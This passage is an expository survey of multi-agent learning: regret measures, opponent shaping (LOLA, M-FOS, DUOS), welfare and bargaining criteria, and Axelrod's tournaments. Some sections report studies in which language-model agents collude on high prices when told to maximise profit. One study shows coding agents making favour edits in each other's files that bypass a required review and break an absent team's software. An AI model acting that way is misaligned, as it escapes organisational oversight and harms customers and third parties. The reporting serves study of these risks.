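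In 2012 Raman Arora and colleagues developed *policy regret* for environments where the agent's loss can depend on its last few actions as well as its current one. Tit-for-tat fits this description because it remembers one round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues argue in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) that a fixed limit on memory is often too restrictive for games. An early move can change the opponent's next move, which changes the agent's reply, and these effects can continue long after any player remembers the early move. A later version of Arora's policy regret, designed for games, compared the agent only with fixed actions and assumed that recent play hardly affects the opponents.

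Liu and colleagues propose *repeated policy regret*, which compares the agent's result with that of the best alternative strategy when all the other players can respond to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, much as in the last column of the table. They also prove that no agent can guarantee low regret of this kind without some restriction on the players' memories. Roughly, the restriction is that players must behave similarly after similar histories.

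An example from Powers and colleagues shows why some restriction is necessary. Suppose the opponent is either Grim or its mirror image, a player who cooperates until the agent *cooperates* and then defects forever. If the agent opens with cooperation against the mirror image, it can get at most 102 points in 100 rounds, although constant defection would have earned 500. If it opens with defection against Grim, it can get at most 104, although 302 was possible. The agent has to make its first move before it knows which opponent it faces, and it can't reverse the effect of a wrong choice.

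In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall found a similar limit for an alternative measure, disappointment. This measure is attractive because minimising it is the same as maximising payoff, but no algorithm can guarantee to eliminate disappointment in general.

### Naming the opponents in advance

As far as Shoham and colleagues knew, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso were the first AI researchers to state formal requirements for an agent that learns alongside other learners. Their first requirement, *rationality*, is that if the other players settle on stationary policies, choosing with the same probabilities in every round, the learner settles on a best response to them in the stage game. Their second, *convergence*, is that the learner itself settles on a stationary policy. No learning rule can be rational and also converge against every opponent, so Bowling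 and Veloso required convergence only in self-play. When two copies of a learner that meets both requirements play each other, they must end up in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, and in chicken the conditions rule out taking turns, because players who alternate never converge to a stationary policy. With the earlier payoffs, two drivers who alternate between daring and yielding average 2 each, compared with 1.5 in the equilibrium where both randomise. Powers and colleagues found convergence to a stationary policy "particularly hard to justify". They also noted that the two conditions guarantee nothing if even one opponent keeps adapting by some other rule.

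They wanted requirements on the payoff an agent receives instead of on how it plays, and they made the expected opponents an explicit part of the definition. For a chosen *target set* of opponents and a small margin $\varepsilon$, their criterion for two-player games has three parts:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in the target set, the agent's average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of what a best response would earn.
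- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, its average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its safety value.
- **Auto-compatibility:** when it plays a copy of itself, the average payoffs are Pareto-efficient.

The agent has to satisfy these requirements with high probability after an initial period of exploration. This allowance deals with the problem of Grim and its mirror image, but it also means an agent can meet the requirements despite a large loss. The algorithm that Powers and colleagues designed for stationary opponents opens by playing one action many times and then another, so that copies can recognise each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes Grim defect forever. The agent can then earn at most 1 per round and still meet the criterion, even though it would be earning 3 if it had only cooperated. Adding Grim to the target set would make no difference, because the criterion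 requires only the best response still available after exploration.

Auto-compatibility is also less demanding than it sounds, because it allows two copies of an agent to earn very unequal payoffs. If they cooperate in a third of the rounds and one exploits the other in the rest, the exploiter averages about 4.3 and the other averages 1. This outcome is still Pareto-efficient and safe.

In chicken, a safe agent has to yield to a driver who always dares, because yielding earns 1 and daring earns 0. Anyone who knows that their opponent is safe should therefore dare in every round and earn 3. So two safe algorithms can't be in equilibrium with each other as learning rules, and no agent can meet both this criterion and Brafman and Tennenholtz's. Powers and colleagues chose safety. They considered the objection that outsiders could exploit an agent if they knew its target set. They answered that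 the safety value limits the harm, and that outsiders may do better by coordinating with the agent where cooperation is possible.

### Shaping how opponents learn

The criteria so far mostly judge an agent by how well it responds to others. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which builds the teaching into the learning rule. Suppose the two agents' strategies have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and expected payoffs $V_1$ and $V_2$. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, as if the opponent were fixed. A LOLA agent instead adjusts it to increase

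$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\alpha\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big),$$

where the added term is the opponent's next learning step, of size $\alpha$. That step depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can choose its own play partly for what the opponent will learn from it. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. Two ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, but two LOLA agents learned something like tit-for-tat.

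LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues avoided some of these problems with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which treats a long series of games as one larger game. Each move in the larger game is a choice of strategy for the next ordinary game, and the agent learns by trial and error which choices lead the opponent to learn behavior that benefits the agent.

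*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this idea to a small language model from Google with about two billion parameters. The shaper and its opponent, both copies of this model, played 20-round games in sets of five. The opponent updated its parameters after every game. The shaper updated only after the whole set, and its prompt included a running count of each combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, when neither agent was a shaper, both learned to defect and earned 1 per round. A shaper led its opponent into outcomes the shaper could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies (a two-action relative of rock-paper-scissors) and chicken. In games where both agents gained from coordinating, shaping improved the pair's results.

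Whether shaping helps the opponent therefore depends on the game and on what the shaper is rewarded for. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) states that, for a method that works on opponents' beliefs, the reward function determines whether the agent moves those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion.

Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on whom they meet in training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no special mechanism for influencing how other agents learn. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly generated opponent with a fixed strategy that responded only to the last round. The agent had to work out from the play which kind of opponent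 it was facing. These agents learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents learned to defect.

They explain this result in stages. Facing many different fixed opponents teaches an agent to identify each one and adapt to it during the game. This makes the agent vulnerable to *extortion*, in which an opponent rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. In a separate test, a new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, until both mostly cooperated. On this account, the agents could learn to cooperate without valuing each other's payoffs.

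In November 2026, Lee, Wang and colleagues went further in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by having a computer discover the learning rule. Their system, DUOS, trains one neural network to update another's strategy after each match. Once trained, DUOS uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. They first trained it against a mixture of 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners that treat their opponent as fixed, 10% opponents that almost always cooperate and 10% that almost always defect. They later added opponents trained to exploit it.

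In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS was cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while the learner was cooperating in 92.9%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches against the naive learner with DUOS using its final strategy throughout. The learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS had changed its strategy during the matches, not just on the final strategy.

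A simpler explanation than mutual extortion for the cooperation between copies is that self-play training credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation then scores 3, one-sided defection 2.5 and mutual defection 1, which makes the game a team problem in which cooperation is best. DUOS was therefore trained for the cooperative prescriptive aim during 40% of its initial training, and for the non-cooperative one during the rest. That is a reasonable way to build an agent that needs to do both, as Tuyls and Parsons wanted, but the copies' cooperation is not evidence that self-interest alone would have produced it.

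### Who justifies the opponents

Designers must choose which opponents their agent should do well against, since no learning algorithm can be optimal against all of them. Shoham and colleagues wanted designers to justify this choice, but asked only that the opponents be reasonable and of interest. Designers of later agents have justified their choices in several ways.

Lee and colleagues test self-play because a successful algorithm will have to play against copies of itself. This is a good reason for software that many people will use, but self-play results show little about how an algorithm will do against a different good algorithm. Gordon observed that the algorithms of the time that guaranteed Pareto-efficient results did so only against themselves or very similar algorithms, because they all made the same take-it-or-leave-it offer.

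Another approach is to prepare for the worst-case opponent. The opponents trained to exploit DUOS could see its current strategy and choose their own after it had moved. Training against them more than halved the amount an opponent could gain from it in matching pennies. This protects the agent from opponents nobody has met yet, but few real opponents will have so much information. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study a similar case, in which the opponent knows the agent's algorithm and plans against it. They point out that no-regret algorithms may then do much worse than others, depending on the opponent's goals. The row player who held fictitious play to 0.67 per round was an opponent of this kind.

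Researchers also test new agents against the leading published algorithms. Powers and colleagues did this more thoroughly than most, using games from a collection with 34 basic types. Their opponents included Q-learning, smoothed fictitious play and several rules from recent papers. But these were a sample of what researchers had invented, and nobody had shown that the sample resembled the agents in any market or on any network.

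Tournament results can change a lot with the list of entrants. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament of chicken in which DUOS came third, with 1.52 points per round. It lost most of its points against M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, which had both trained only against naive learners and had learned to drive straight on. DUOS did not yield either, so they mostly crashed, like Stone's two bullies. In a version without SHAPER, DUOS came first with 1.81, using the same learning rule.

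Descriptive evidence is the best kind for designing an agent that will work in a known setting. A company that wants a bidding agent can study how its rivals have bid, and Erev and Roth's methods would give it some idea of how they will learn. The company could then use data to defend its choice of which opponents to design for. But the evidence may become outdated, because the rivals can study the new agent too and may replace their own software once the agent starts to win.

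## Joint welfare and the choice between good outcomes

Whether an auction leaves its bidders better off as a group is a normative question, and answering it requires a standard for comparing outcomes. Work on cooperation usually uses *joint welfare*, a measure of how well a group does, computed from the payoffs of all its members. Joint welfare can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same outcomes differently.

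### Three outcomes and four criteria

Suppose Ann and Ben could run a business together in three ways. One is worth 9 to Ann and 2 to Ben, another is worth 6 to Ann and 4 to Ben, and the last is worth 4.5 to each. If they can't agree, there is no business and both get zero, which theorists call the *disagreement point*.

All three outcomes are Pareto-efficient, since moving from any of them to another makes either Ann or Ben worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore tells them not to walk away, but not which business to run. Three common measures do rank the outcomes:

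| Outcome (Ann, Ben) | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9, 2** | **11** | 18 | 2 |
| **6, 4** | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| **4.5, 4.5** | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

A utilitarian would maximise the sum, and an egalitarian of one kind would maximise the payoff of whoever is worst off. The product is the basis of the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. If an outcome gives the players $u_1$ and $u_2$, and disagreement would give them $d_1$ and $d_2$, Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises

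$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2).$$

Each measure has a different winner here, and this would still be true if Ann and Ben could choose among the outcomes at random.

Nash's solution also depends on the fallback. If Ben could earn 3 by himself, the product of the gains would be 6 × 1 = 6 at (6, 4) and 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 at (4.5, 4.5), so Nash's solution would move to the equal split. The sum would still be highest at (9, 2), where Ben would get less than he could by refusing to take part. This is why theorists don't usually count maximising the sum as a bargaining solution, according to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), although there are other arguments for it. Designers of learning agents have to specify a fallback for each agent, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that they usually leave it implicit.

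Theorists defend these rules by listing their properties. Nash's is the only one that is efficient, treats the players symmetrically, doesn't depend on the units of either player's payoffs, and doesn't change when an unpicked option disappears. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list another property that Nash's rule lacks, that nobody should lose when an option improves. If (9, 2) becomes (13, 2), its product rises to 26, the highest of the three, so Nash's rule picks it and Ben's payoff falls from 4 to 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same share of the most they could have gained, avoids this problem, but it can change when an unpicked option disappears.

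*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the decision between such rules "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". A better algorithm can find the highest product sooner, but it can't show whether the product is the right thing to maximise.

Nash's solution also has a descriptive use. If two players take turns making offers and both lose by waiting, the equilibrium division approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient. This is a prediction about rational bargainers, and it could be correct even if the division were unfair. When the players are impatient, whoever makes the first offer gets more, and more training does not remove this advantage.

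### What a well-defined problem takes for granted

Dafoe and colleagues wanted cooperative AI to have a precise scope, unlike vaguer ideas such as "beneficial AI". They wrote that, for a given situation and set of agents, the problem of improving joint welfare is "relatively well defined and unambiguous".

This is true if improving joint welfare means finding an outcome that is better for everyone than the current one. When Ann and Ben are stuck at zero, all three businesses qualify. It is much less true if it means finding the best outcome for the pair. Dafoe and colleagues seem to have known this. They describe a social planner as pursuing "some notion of social welfare", without specifying which. In their example of pandemic preparedness, countries must agree on a "fair (enough) division" of the investment. They also ask whether the usual axioms of social choice are right for institutions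 that serve both people and machines.

The claim also takes the agents' preferences as given. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the task of aligning a machine's preferences with its user's intentions to alignment research. That division of labour is reasonable when preferences are fixed. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) instead models language models as agents that weigh their own payoff against everyone's total, with weights that shift during the interaction. Agents in similar positions move towards maximising the total, while agents in very different positions reach some other efficient outcome. If this is right, such an agent's preferences depend partly on whom it is bargaining with. We could count only the preferences of the people the agents act for, but those people may gain by misreporting them. Economists can design rules that make honest reporting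 the best strategy in some settings, such as when the parties can compensate each other with money, but not in all.

Using the sum or the minimum also assumes that we can compare one agent's payoffs with another's. In game theory, a payoff only has to represent what a player prefers. If we multiply all of Ben's payoffs by 10, he will still make the same choices, even among gambles, so the new numbers describe him as well as the old ones did. The outcomes are now (9, 20), (6, 40) and (4.5, 45). The highest sum has moved from the top row of the table to the bottom, and the highest minimum from the bottom to the top. The middle row still has the highest product.

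Anyone who uses the sum or the minimum is therefore claiming that a point for Ann is worth as much as a point for Ben. Many people would accept this for years of life. The claim's meaning is less clear for a person and a company, or for two programs whose designers chose their rewards separately.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a practical version of the problem in some training methods that encourage cooperation by comparing agents' rewards, on the assumption that the agent who earns more has been less cooperative. In an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, this can make a defector look more cooperative than the partner it is exploiting. The paper proposes scaling each agent's reward to that agent's own range before comparing them.

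Using the same correction to choose an outcome can make the choice depend on an option that has no chance of being the compromise. Ann's payoffs range from 0 to 9 and Ben's from 0 to 4.5. When both ranges are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, (6, 4) has the highest sum at 1.56, ahead of 1.5 for the equal split. Adding an option worth 18 to Ann and nothing to Ben doubles Ann's range, and the equal split then comes first with 1.25. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which deals with compromise between agents that cannot communicate, argues against adding up normalised payoffs. It suggests Nash's solution as a focal point, one that each party could expect the others to choose. That expectation gives agents a reason to choose it too, but it is not evidence that the outcome is fair.

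### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues asked what happens when two companies each train a negotiating agent without agreeing on standards, and the agents then meet. They used the term *normative disagreement* for differences over which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

Their simplest case is a variant of the game about the opera and the football match, in which two people choose between concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. In the symmetric version, an evening together is worth 3 to the one who prefers that composer and 2 to the other. If they choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average, and every impartial measure of welfare supports this solution. In the asymmetric version, going to Bach together gives them 4 and 1, going to Stravinsky together gives them 2 each, and going separately gives them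 nothing. Bach has the highest total, Stravinsky the highest minimum, and the coin toss, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, the highest product.

Suppose one agent aims for the highest total and the other for the highest minimum. One then goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, and both get zero every time, which is the worst result by either agent's standard. Neither agent is being selfish or unreasonable. Stastny and colleagues think some demands are unreasonable, such as insisting on (1, 11) when (15, 10) is available, because no impartial measure would support them. Disagreements are more difficult when an impartial measure supports each side.

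They tested this with two kinds of learning algorithm: LOLA, the opponent-shaping method, which has no explicit standard of welfare, and a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. The tit-for-tat agents first learn a cooperative way to play that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, then punish opponents who depart from it. Some of them maximised the sum of payoffs, and others used a measure that also penalised inequality.

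The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a video game about collecting coins, and a bargaining counterpart to each. In the bargaining coin game, two coins appear at a time. The players must act together to collect one, and only a player whose colour matches the other can collect it. Always collecting the shared coin gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the other player could sometimes take a coin alone.

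To avoid favouring one standard, Stastny and colleagues gave a pair full marks if its result was the best possible under *any* of the measures in the experiment. Agents that had trained together did well, but testing only in self-play would not have shown how separately trained agents perform. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, separately trained agents usually cooperated too. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse even if they shared a standard, and much worse if they didn't. LOLA had the same trouble although nobody had given it a standard, because different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes.

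The tit-for-tat agents failed in two ways. In the concert game, they didn't treat the other agent's choice as defection, but they had no other way to respond to it. In the coin game, they sometimes mistook an attempt to be fair for defection and punished it.

The proposed remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which accepts a set of standards instead of just one. If its opponent seems to be following a different standard, the agent chooses again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards in that set. In the experiments, coordination broke down only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

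But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either standard will end up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. Ignoring the first few rounds, this turns the designers' choice in the concert game into a game of chicken:

| | Stravinsky fan's agent is flexible | Stravinsky fan's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Bach fan's agent insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

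Each designer would like to insist if the other is flexible, but both lose everything if they both insist. The remedy therefore moves part of the bargaining problem from the agents to the people who write their lists of standards. Stastny and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. They also acknowledged that their agents knew each other's rewards, which real companies would have reason to hide, and that the designers had to supply the possible standards in advance. The agents could also agree on a bad standard.

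### Bargaining between language models

Later researchers have mostly focused on reaching one of the good outcomes. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy to reward cooperation, and proves that a simple version has two efficient equilibria. Two players want the same neutral territory, and each prefers a different equilibrium. The paper suggests that skilled players should be able to reach one of the two by negotiating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), however, calls it contentious that anyone can always identify the "right" equilibrium.

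In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four ways to support cooperation: repeating a game, giving players reputations, letting a mediator act for them and allowing contracts. They proved that each of these can sustain any outcome that everybody prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. If Ann and Ben each got zero in equilibrium, this result would cover all three of their businesses. The theorem removes an obstacle to cooperation but gives no reason to prefer one business to another. Their experiments use social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where it is fairly clear what cooperating means.

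*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and found that they agreed easily but rarely reached an efficient deal. Claude reached the efficient frontier most often, in 21.2% of tasks, though many of its deals were lopsided. GPT-5.4 reached it in 14.5%. Each made deals that were both efficient and fair in a little over 8% of tasks. A deal counted as fair if the product of the two sides' shares met a minimum. On the frontier, that test would allow a split as uneven as 72 to 28, so a stricter one would have produced an even lower figure.

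Equal positions can also make agreement harder. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had language-model agents bargain over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles. They agreed in 35% of trials when the two traffic densities differed, but in under 7% when they were equal. A coin toss is the obvious solution to the symmetric concert game, but it only works if both players are willing to use it. The agents in this study had aggressive objectives, and with equal traffic neither side had an obvious claim to more of the road.

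In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied agents that divide resources among other people. Two language models argued over how to divide three intensive-care beds and limited staff and medicine among eight hospital patients. One model consulted documents on an ethical framework. The other either had no framework or was instructed to favour certain groups over patients with greater clinical need. After three rounds, their joint allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither would have met alone. But the arguments only partly moderated the biased agents, and an agent with an assigned framework didn't consistently make the allocation that the framework recommends.

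Chaki and colleagues link these limits to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. But the theorem is only about rankings. If we can also compare the sizes of people's gains, adding them up gives a consistent group ranking. So how much the theorem limits the two agents depends on the same premise about comparing payoffs.

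If designers don't choose a standard, the model may already have one. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that language models asked to allocate a society's resources strongly favoured the highest total, which often led to severe inequality. Social persuasion could easily change their strategies. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents negotiate and make commitments based on shared values. This might help agents find a common standard, but an agent could falsely claim to hold a principle to get a better deal, and the proposal leaves open how to prevent that.

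### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

The calculations so far have left out any customers Ann and Ben's business may have. Dafoe and colleagues' claim refers to a "set of agents", and choosing that set implicitly decides whose welfare counts.

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they get 3 each from high prices and 1 each from low ones. Now add eight customers who each get 1 from low prices and 0.25 from high ones. For the shops alone, high prices are better by every criterion. If we also count the customers, without changing how the shops behave, low prices give a total of 10 instead of 8, and also have the higher product and the higher minimum. Moving from low prices to high ones is also no longer a Pareto improvement, because it hurts the customers.

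Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can find their way to high prices. They simulated two firms, each with its own Q-learning program, which chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous period. To measure the result, they compared the average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profit $\pi^N$ in the one-period equilibrium and the profit $\pi^M$ that a monopolist would make from the two products:

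$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

Competition gives a value of 0 and perfect collusion a value of 1. Across the learning settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues call this last stage a "return to cooperation", the normal usage in game theory, though it means customers lose the lower prices.

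Calvano and colleagues checked whether the programs were colluding or had failed to learn the best strategy, which could also have produced high prices. When they made the programs give little weight to future profits, so that punishment hardly mattered, $\Delta$ fell to 0.16, and much of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. $\Delta$ was also low when the programs had no memory. These results support the claim that the strategies depended on the threat of punishment.

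The learning was so slow that it was doubtful firms would ever see the effect in practice. In the middle of the range of settings, it took an average of 850,000 periods to finish, or more than 2,000 years at one price a day, though prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models don't need such a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of models in plain language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or explaining how demand worked. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of long-term profit brought the firms close to monopoly profits. Instructions that mentioned selling more by cutting the price led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A 2026 version of the study found that the results held for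 GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues also tested why this happened. They rewound a simulation, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices, so this reasoning was at least part of the cause.

Pricing algorithms also appear to have raised prices in real markets. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites several field studies of this, including one of American rental housing. As the paper's title suggests, firms can also end up with high prices because their software uses a wrong model of demand, without any strategy of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues would not call that collusion. Tenants pay the higher rent in either case, though the difference matters for describing the software and may matter to a court.

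The effect is not always harmful. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the arguments in favour of these algorithms. They respond faster to market conditions, and some evidence suggests that this lowers rents during downturns. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also give cartel members more reason to undercut each other when they expect high demand. Judging whether a particular pricing system does harm therefore requires evidence, including evidence of how it affects customers.

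### Favours that outsiders pay for

Harmful cooperation doesn't require a profit motive. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied pairs of coding agents that worked on separate tasks in a shared project. Each agent owned some of the files and was supposed to ask a reviewer for any change it needed in the other's files. When the reviewer was unavailable, the agent that owned the files often made the change as a favour. The agents had no shared reward and no instruction to help, and in some cases the owner hadn't been asked. Every agent stayed within its own permissions, but together they bypassed the review.

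All four models in the study did this. Some of the favours broke software belonging to a team that wasn't present, even though there was a safe way to help. The models differed a lot in how often they caused this damage, and one nearly always found a safe alternative. Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer reduced the favours but didn't stop them, because owners could still see the requests and volunteer. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours. Feedback about the damage made favours safer but didn't reduce how often they happened.

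If we count only the two agents, most of this looks like successful cooperation, since one got help and the other still finished its own work. Choudhury and colleagues count harm to anyone other than the agent that receives the favour, so they can identify the cases in which the absent team lost. Some favours harmed nobody, however, and would be acceptable if judged by payoffs alone. An organisation might still object, because it set up the review to decide which changes were acceptable, and the agents couldn't be sure in advance that a change was safe. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more broadly that arrangements lose legitimacy when the people they affect have no meaningful control, and that cooperation suffers as a result, so on this view a good total outcome is not enough.

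Dafoe and colleagues anticipated much of this, listing collusion and the exclusion of outsiders among the risks of their programme, with students sharing answers in an exam as one example. They still thought that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate would probably do more good than harm. Their main argument was that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. But that harm can exceed the benefit, as in the pricing example, where the shops gain 4 between them and the customers lose 6. The hypothesis is more plausible where the improvement is widely shared, for instance if customers also have agents that can search and bargain for them. Dafoe and colleagues left open the question of when this condition holds.

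Designers can also include a party in the welfare measure when it is unclear whether that party should count. *GTAlign* (2025) trains AI assistants to increase what it calls social welfare, defined as $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's payoff and $L$ is a payoff assigned to the language model. An answer worth 9 to the user and 1 to the model scores 3, the same as an answer worth 3 to each, so the user's payoff can fall by two thirds without reducing social welfare as defined here.

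## What multi-agent benchmarks reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule. The rule defines success, regardless of the designers' aim. To know what a benchmark measures, we need to know whose payoff goes into the score and which other agents take part. We can then ask whether the score supports the claim researchers make from it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for a tournament. He received fourteen and added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program with the most total points won.

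Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won Axelrod's first tournament. It averaged 504 points per match, while steady mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Grim, entered by the economist James Friedman, came seventh with 473. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could learn from the first results when they designed their programs.

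Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments scored each program by its own total, so they served the non-cooperative prescriptive aim, with the other entries as the opponents. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first tournament as a "primer" on how to play the game effectively. The result is useful advice for someone who expects to face a similar set of opponents.

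People soon found other uses for the tournaments. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) combined the results with a mathematical model to explain how cooperation could start and survive among organisms, from bacteria to primates. In *How to Promote Cooperation* (1992), Axelrod wrote that others had used the work as a source of hypotheses about fish, birds, bats, monkeys and nations, and of advice on promoting cooperation. He thought people cited it so often partly because they wanted a "hardheaded" rationale for cooperating.

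The explanation of animal behaviour is a descriptive claim. A program's victory over other programs can suggest that bats reciprocate, but testing this requires observing bats. The hardheaded rationale is for readers who already think cooperation is good and would like to hear that it also benefits the cooperator. In the first tournament, tit-for-tat had the highest individual score, and its matches also had the highest average combined score, about 1,011 points out of a possible 1,200. But this agreement between individual and joint success depended on which 15 programs were playing.

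### How much the entrants mattered

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It does well by getting a decent score against nearly everyone, so its rank depends heavily on who else enters. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) re-analysed the published scores of the first tournament. The eight programs that never defected first scored about 600 against each other. Downing and Graaskamp, two other programs that Axelrod had already called "kingmakers", largely determined the order among the eight.

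Downing tried to estimate how its opponent responded to its moves, and it opened with two defections. Tit-for-tat punished these but forgave Downing as soon as it cooperated, and each scored 597 points. Grim never forgave the defections and scored 207 against Downing. Tit-for-tat in effect taught Downing to cooperate, and it benefited from this because the tournament happened to include an opponent that learned.

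Each match is independent, so we can remove the two kingmakers from the score table and recalculate the averages. Tit-for-tat then falls from first place to eighth, behind the seven other programs that never defected first. It is poor at exploiting weak opponents. Against the random program, it scored 441 points, while Grim scored 598.

Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They divided the programs into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going through to a final, and calculated the result for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi, which came second in the original tournament, won 30%.

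Rapoport and colleagues then ranked the programs by how many opponents each had outscored, which put tit-for-tat last. This is a strange criterion for a game in which both players can gain. Joss, a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes defects without provocation, beat tit-for-tat by 230 to 225, though each could have scored 600. They are more convincing when they complain that Axelrod never defined "effective", which could refer to a player's own payoff, the joint payoff or the margin over the opponent. Entrants were told in the contest rules to maximise their own points, but readers who took the result as general advice had no such instruction.

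The result of the second tournament is more robust. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. They also calculated the effect of adding every combination of one to four later strategies from a library of 209. Tit-for-tat won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many strategies were added.

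But the programs in the original field cooperated on 75% of moves. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before, and many had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed by accident, Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. When they added all 209 later strategies at once, Borufsen's program was again the best of the original entries, but it came 16th, and most of the strategies above it were computer-trained. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes an earlier tournament of 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

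So tit-for-tat was a good choice for the second tournament and would have been a poor one for many others. Like Axelrod, Powers and colleagues scored each agent by its own payoff, but they varied the game as well as the opponents. They used GAMUT, a program that generates many types of game, so their results are better evidence than Axelrod's of how an algorithm performs across games.

### Team scores and focal populations

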